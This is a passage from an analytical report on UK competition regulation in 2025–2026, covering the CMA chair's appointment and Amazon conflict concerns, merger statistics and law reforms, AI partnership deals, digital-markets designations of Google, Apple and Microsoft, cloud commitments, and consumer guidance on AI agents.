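This rule is reasonable for a deal the CMA is already examining, but it helps less in deciding which markets to examine, because the CMA may not know about a harm until it looks for one. John Fingleton, a former head of the CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, has a more basic objection to growth duties. He told a UK parliamentary committee that they make regulators settle trade-offs that are "fundamentally political". He was speaking about regulators in general, and his main example was nuclear safety.

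Other critics say there is little trade-off in competition policy. George Dibb of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, told DIGIT that enforcing competition rules "isn't anti-business", and that weaker rules would let dominant firms hold back innovation and investment. Bokkerink and Cardell had made nearly the same case to ministers.

The disagreement is therefore about what puts investors off. Gurr said investments may take 10 to 30 years to pay back, so companies hold off when the rules are uncertain. He also said UK business investment had been the lowest in the G7 for about 15 years. But when Yang asked whether the CMA had contributed to this, Gurr said he was not the best person to comment on the past and offered no evidence that it had.

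However, Gurr also described a case in which a regulator had helped attract investment by forcing a market open. Alison Griffiths, who used to work for a financial technology trade body, observed that the UK industry ranked third in the world for inward investment, even though the country's legal system and skills were the same for every sector. Gurr partly credited open banking, a CMA intervention that made banks' data available to newcomers. Griffiths doubted that it was the main cause.

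### Independence and Amazon

Joshua Reynolds asked what Gurr's appointment implied about Bokkerink's warning. Gurr thought independent experts should make the CMA's decisions in particular cases, and an elected government should set the priorities that guide them. He said he had seen "absolutely no interference of any kind in individual decisions" in 12 months. He also suggested that the CMA had lacked a clear steer in the past and had risked having to invent its own priorities.

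His distinction matches the law, and nobody on the committee gave an example of a minister interfering in a case, but it does not fully answer the objection. Ministers had replaced a chair in the middle of his term without giving a public reason, and his successors will know that the same could happen to them. A regulator in that position might avoid decisions that ministers would dislike without being asked, and this would be hard to detect from outside. MPs also worried about a government plan to abolish the independent panel that decides phase 2 merger cases. Gurr supported the plan because he thought the panel was not accountable enough to Parliament.

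The questions about Amazon were more specific. The CMA's board was due to consider within months whether to investigate cloud services under the digital markets regime, and Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers. Charlie Maynard listed British inquiries into the company since 2012, including ones into its prices, fake reviews and its partnership with Anthropic. He said it did not "sit very well" that someone who had been fending off the regulator now led it. Gurr specifically recalled only one matter involving the CMA from his years at Amazon, which was the company's minority stake in the delivery firm Deliveroo.

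Gurr replied that ministers had wanted a chair with experience of large international digital businesses, and that any such person would have dealt with regulators. He had sold all his Amazon shares when he became interim chair and had no remaining financial link to the company. That removed the financial conflict, but not the impression that ministers had chosen a chair friendly to the large technology firms the CMA regulates. Tim Cowen, one of the lawyers who had called the CMA's 2023 report too lenient, said the appointment was "a bad look". In openDemocracy's *Nothing to see here*, the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton called it "very positive" for Big Tech.

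Byrne asked Gurr whether he would withdraw from any decision on giving Amazon strategic market status. Gurr said he would decide case by case, and that all the advice he had received so far was that he did not need to withdraw. Small groups that he did not sit on decided individual digital markets cases, but he explained that they had to take account of general direction from the board, which he chaired. When Byrne told him that the perception would be a problem, Gurr accepted that it would be "challenging" for him to join such a group in an Amazon case.

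### The permanent appointment

The committee published its report on 26 February. It found that Gurr had the competence and independence to do the job, but criticised ministers for considering only one candidate, which it called "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process". Retail Sector had reported that his selection followed an open competition. The business department told openDemocracy that it did not accept the criticisms and praised Gurr's work with the CMA's leadership to reform the organisation.

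Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* lists the committee's four recommendations to ministers:

- state in the steer that the pursuit of growth must not risk a concentration of markets that reduces competition or harms consumers
- reaffirm the CMA's operational independence in individual decisions
- make clear that they expect rigorous use of the powers in the DMCC Act
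- consider requiring Gurr to withdraw from any decision on Amazon's strategic market status

Byrne added that operational independence "must be protected in fact, not just in theory". The recommendations were not binding, and the government confirmed Gurr's appointment on 27 February, the day after the report came out.

Gurr reportedly withdrew soon afterwards from any decision on whether to open such an investigation into Amazon. The board he chairs makes that decision, so his withdrawal addressed the most obvious conflict of interest. The CMA ultimately did not open one.

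### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and critics saw a chance to change the steer. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2026) and 15 other organisations wrote to him that month. They complained that the government's message to the CMA had been that the UK "must be open to (big) business", and asked for a new steer encouraging the regulator to act independently against concentrated markets. They said they opposed monopoly, not technology, and argued that dominant firms, mostly American, were suppressing British growth.

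Macfarlanes thought the request had some chance of success. Burnham had expressed concern about large technology firms' advantages over smaller British ones, and Byrne was his close ally. A second steer so soon after the first would have been unprecedented, but it would have let the new government quickly tell the CMA what it expected.

IPPR then made a similar proposal in *Bottleneck Britain*. It blamed the problem on a lack of support from senior politicians and found no fault with the DMCC Act itself. It wanted ministers to declare that bold enforcement supports growth, and to prioritise lowering barriers for new competitors over investment by established firms. According to Lawson, Bokkerink had shared his reflections with the report's author.

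Burnham's government kept the steer. Menon (2026), in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy*, reported on 3 September that the decision came from Jonathan Reynolds, who had returned as business minister. Reynolds had accepted Bokkerink's resignation and issued the steer when he previously held the post.

In a speech four days later, Hayter said a new steer was "a question for the government". He welcomed the government's assurance that it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary". That assurance partly meets the committee's request for rigorous enforcement, but the steer still lacks the warning about market concentration that the MPs had wanted.

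## What the CMA did under the growth mandate, 2025–2026

The charge of deregulation rests mainly on the CMA's merger statistics and its preference for voluntary promises in digital markets. The merger figures below come from the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers considered, formally or informally | 848 | 1,037 | 881 |
| Phase 1 investigations | 56 | 38 | 39 |
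| Phase 2 investigations | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Mergers blocked | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mergers abandoned in phase 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The biggest fall came in 2024, when Bokkerink was still chair and ministers had barely begun to press the CMA on growth. But figures for financial years show a further decline under Gurr. The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom market insights* gives 54 phase 1 cases in the year to March 2024, 41 the next year and 32 the year after. Case review meetings, which the CMA holds when it has significant concerns about a deal in phase 1, fell from 32 to 20 and then to seven.

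MPs have said that the CMA vetoed "zero" mergers. That fits the calendar year 2025, for which the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026) counted eight significant interventions, none of them a prohibition. It does not fit the financial year, because in early 2026 the CMA blocked Aramark's purchase of Entier, a rival in catering for offshore platforms, as Ashurst's *CMA Merger Watch* (2026) records. The CMA's own table probably lists this case under 2025 because the investigation began then.

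The other prohibition concerned Spreadex and Sporting Index, two sports spread-betting firms. The CMA had already blocked the merger, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal sent the case back, and the CMA again concluded that Spreadex must undo the deal. According to Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers*, two of the CMA's four phase 2 decisions in the year to March 2026 were prohibitions.

The CMA explains the low numbers by saying that most mergers raise no competition concern, which is true but was also true in 2023, so it does not explain the decline. Compass Lexecon attributes the drop to a change in the CMA's approach, not a lack of deals. Firms can send the CMA a short briefing paper to find out whether it wants to investigate, and the consultancy thinks the CMA now lets through deals that it would once have called in. Macfarlanes' figures support this. Firms sent a record 217 briefing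 papers in 2025–26, but the CMA itself called in only nine of that year's 32 phase 1 cases, compared with 26 of 41 the year before.

The statistics cannot show whether any of the deals that the CMA left alone harmed competition. The CMA still challenges mergers between direct competitors, which were the subject of all four phase 2 decisions. None of the four concerned AI. In October 2026 the CMA also provisionally found that the Nexfibre joint venture's proposed $2.7 billion purchase of Substantial Group, the UK's second-largest alternative fibre provider, could harm competition, according to Law360's *CMA Worries Nexfibre's $2.7B Deal Could Hinder Competition*.

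The AI partnerships raised a different concern, that a supplier of computing power could gain influence over a developer that depends on it. Macfarlanes found that links between suppliers and customers featured in about a quarter of phase 1 cases in 2025–26, but led the CMA to find harm in only one, Schlumberger–ChampionX.

### Changes to merger law

While the CMA was opening fewer merger cases, its legal reach grew in one important respect. The DMCC Act changed the thresholds for deals completed on or after 1 January 2025:

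- **Turnover:** the target's UK turnover must exceed £100 million, up from £70 million.
- **Share of supply:** the 25% test remains, but at least one of the firms must now have UK turnover above £10 million.
- **Hybrid test:** the CMA can also review a deal if one firm has a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK.

The hybrid test matters most for AI because the two firms don't have to sell the same thing. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), a legal guide, suggests that Parliament had in mind "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a possible rival early, and deals between firms at different stages of a supply chain. The CMA first used the test in November 2025 to review S&P Global's purchase of the ship-tracking business ORBCOMM AIS, which it cleared.

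In January 2026, the UK government proposed further changes in *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026). The CMA could measure share of supply only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers, and could no longer use "some other criterion, of whatever nature". It would also have to assess material influence and de facto control using a closed list of factors: shareholdings and votes, board seats, vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

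The CMA supported both lists. In *Pushing ahead*, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expected the lists to make little practical difference because the remaining factors are so broad.

The proposal to abolish the independent panel is more contentious. Committees of the CMA's board would decide phase 2 cases instead. Ministers argue that the CMA's leaders answer to Parliament for decisions in which the law bars them from taking part. *Refining the UK's competition regime* (2026), a response from the technology trade body CCIA, warns that concentrating power inside the CMA could increase confirmation bias.

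The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* points to safeguards: non-executives would fill at least half the seats, and a finding of harm would need a two-thirds majority. But the CMA also explains that its board sets policy with the government's steer in mind, and could ensure that the people deciding mergers have regard to that policy. This would bring the steer closer to individual cases, which weakens the distinction Gurr drew for MPs between setting priorities and deciding cases. The CMA had concerns about a separate proposal to give ministers a formal role in more of its guidance.

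In *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, Paul, Weiss questioned why radical change was necessary when interventions had already fallen sharply. The government nevertheless included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. Two days later, Norton Rose Fulbright noted that ministers had yet to publish the bill or their formal response to the consultation.

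### The AI deals under the new tests

No authority has applied these tests to the 2024 AI deals, which are too old for the new thresholds to cover. The analysis below is inferred from the published facts.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither threshold in 2024. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, so it would also miss the higher turnover threshold, and the two firms' combined share of supply would still be too small. The hybrid test would probably change the result. Amazon has up to 40% of UK cloud spending and far more than £350 million in UK turnover, and Anthropic had UK sales. If Amazon's cloud share exceeded 33%, the CMA would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which it left open in 2024.

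The CMA might still have found no material influence, as it did with Google's stake in Anthropic. The proposed list would still allow it to look for such influence, because computing contracts and consultation rights fall under commercial or consultancy arrangements.

Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team would meet the current share of supply test, as it met the old one. The proposed list would make this harder, because the CMA measured the firms' shares by visits to chatbot websites. The CMA could argue that visits are a quantity. If that failed, it could use Microsoft's share of cloud spending, which is a measure of value, under the hybrid test.

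The proposals also do not change the definition of an enterprise, on which the Inflection decision depended. AI partnerships probably fall within the law more easily now than they did in 2024, so if the CMA reviews fewer of them, the thresholds are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Google and Apple

The CMA began using its digital markets powers in January 2025, the month Gurr arrived. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, it opened three SMS investigations that month and completed them in October. It designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, and Google for general search and search advertising. These were the first designations under the regime, and they suggest that the CMA was not simply deregulating.

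A designation allows the CMA to set rules but does not itself impose any. For app stores, the CMA accepted commitments from Apple and Google instead of imposing binding conduct requirements. *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the regulator as turning from "ball-breaker to deal-maker". The CMA defends its choice by arguing that commitments bring results sooner and that it can return to formal powers if they fail.

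That defence is fairly strong for app stores, because the CMA has already designated both companies and could move straight to drafting requirements. The CMA's capacity to do so is less certain, because the Digital Markets Unit, which runs the regime, has shrunk to 62 staff, and the board considers available resources when it chooses cases.

The CMA was firmer on search. In June 2026 it ordered Google to improve attribution in AI search and give publishers ways to opt out, according to an Indian Express headline listed on NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. These measures affect AI competition because publishers supply much of the material AI tools use to write answers. A publisher that cannot refuse Google this use without disappearing from search has little power to bargain over it.

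### Cloud services

The CMA's market investigation into cloud services, from which most AI developers get their computing power, began in October 2023. On 31 July 2025 the independent group running it concluded that competition was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). The group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*).

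The group had found three main problems. Cloud companies charge egress fees when customers move data out. Different providers' services work poorly together, so customers find it hard to switch or to use several at once. Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure, which makes that software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

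The board did not follow the recommendation. Its decision, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) on 31 March 2026, relied on voluntary steps by the two companies. Both agreed to:

- waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch provider
- lower the fees for customers who use several clouds
- introduce products that connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's
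- provide a clear process for requesting technical information and features

The CMA acknowledged that the effect of these steps "remains to be seen" and promised a review in six months. It did not open an SMS case on cloud, and so opened none against Amazon. Gurr had withdrawn from the decision.

Kirkwood (2026) stressed in *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments* that the board had departed from its own investigators' advice. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework "will not provide real impact" (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*). But Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud investigation, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" and thought voluntary changes reduced the risk of unintended consequences (The Stack, *AWS, Azure offer data egress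 sweeteners at the point of a sword*).

The CMA's argument from speed is only partly convincing. The fee cuts arrived sooner than binding rules could have if the CMA had opened an SMS case in March 2026. But by then it had waited eight months since its cloud investigation ended, and an SMS investigation must finish within nine months. If it had opened cases in August 2025, it could have been ready to designate both companies by the following May. Escalation would also be slower than in app stores, because the CMA would have to investigate and designate the cloud companies before it could impose binding rules.

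*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 16 October that, at the six-month review, the two companies had cut switching fees but the CMA wanted further action. The CMA kept a full SMS investigation under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

In November the CMA asked developers about two technical obstacles to switching cloud providers: identity and access management (IAM) systems, which control who can access what, and Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). Responses were due on 3 December. More than three years after the investigation began, the CMA had still imposed no binding rules on cloud services.

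### Microsoft's business software and AI assistants

The board did act on Microsoft's software licensing, where it had seen no material progress. On 14 May 2026 it opened an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, office applications, databases and related security services. On 16 October it proposed to designate the company. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page, updated on 2 December with the responses received, gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

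This is the CMA's most direct intervention so far in competition between AI products. In 2024 it had warned about firms bundling their own models with office software, as Microsoft does with Copilot. By March 2026 some rivals had told it that they faced limits on integrating with Microsoft's software. The CMA wants organisations to be able to "mix-and-match" AI tools from different suppliers. It names Copilot, Claude Enterprise and Enterprise GPT as products already in common use.

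Integration matters because an office assistant needs access to emails, documents and calendars, and most UK businesses keep many of these in Microsoft's products. A rival with a better model could still lose to Copilot if it had worse access. Conduct requirements could make Microsoft give competing assistants comparable access, or change licence terms that favour its own services. The CMA published a roadmap of possible interventions with its proposed decision, but designation alone would not put any of them into force.

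Timing may limit the benefit. About eight months passed between Google's designation in search and the June 2026 order. At that pace, the first binding rules for Microsoft would arrive in autumn 2027, and many organisations may have settled on an assistant by then. Microsoft could also offer commitments, and judging by its record, the CMA would probably consider them seriously.

### Consumer law and AI agents

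Ministers had asked for firm consumer enforcement as well as growth, and the CMA has become more active in this area. Its power to fine companies directly for breaking consumer law took effect in April 2025. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counted 20 investigations by mid-October 2026, including one into Microsoft. Since April 2026, the CMA had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines.

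In 2026 the CMA also issued guidance on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user with some independence. It applied the same principles when Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must make an agent's risks and limits clear, let users control what it can access and do, and write fair terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The agent must also work as marketed.

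Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier and changed its terms and conditions after discussions. The CMA did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much they helped consumers. The CMA said it would watch how Muse worked and would "not hesitate to act".

This is the same cooperative approach that critics dislike in cloud services, but here the CMA can escalate more easily. Consumer law already binds Meta, and the CMA can investigate and fine the company without designating it first. Early contact also let the CMA secure changes before consumers began using the product, which a later enforcement case could not have done.

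Checking how an agent behaves is harder than reading its terms. The January 2026 consultation proposed letting the CMA require companies to test or demonstrate their algorithms in consumer and competition cases, as it already can in digital markets cases. The CMA supported the idea and asked for the power to cover more than algorithms. The summary of the Competition Reform Bill in May did not mention the power, though Norton Rose Fulbright cautioned that ministers had not necessarily dropped it.
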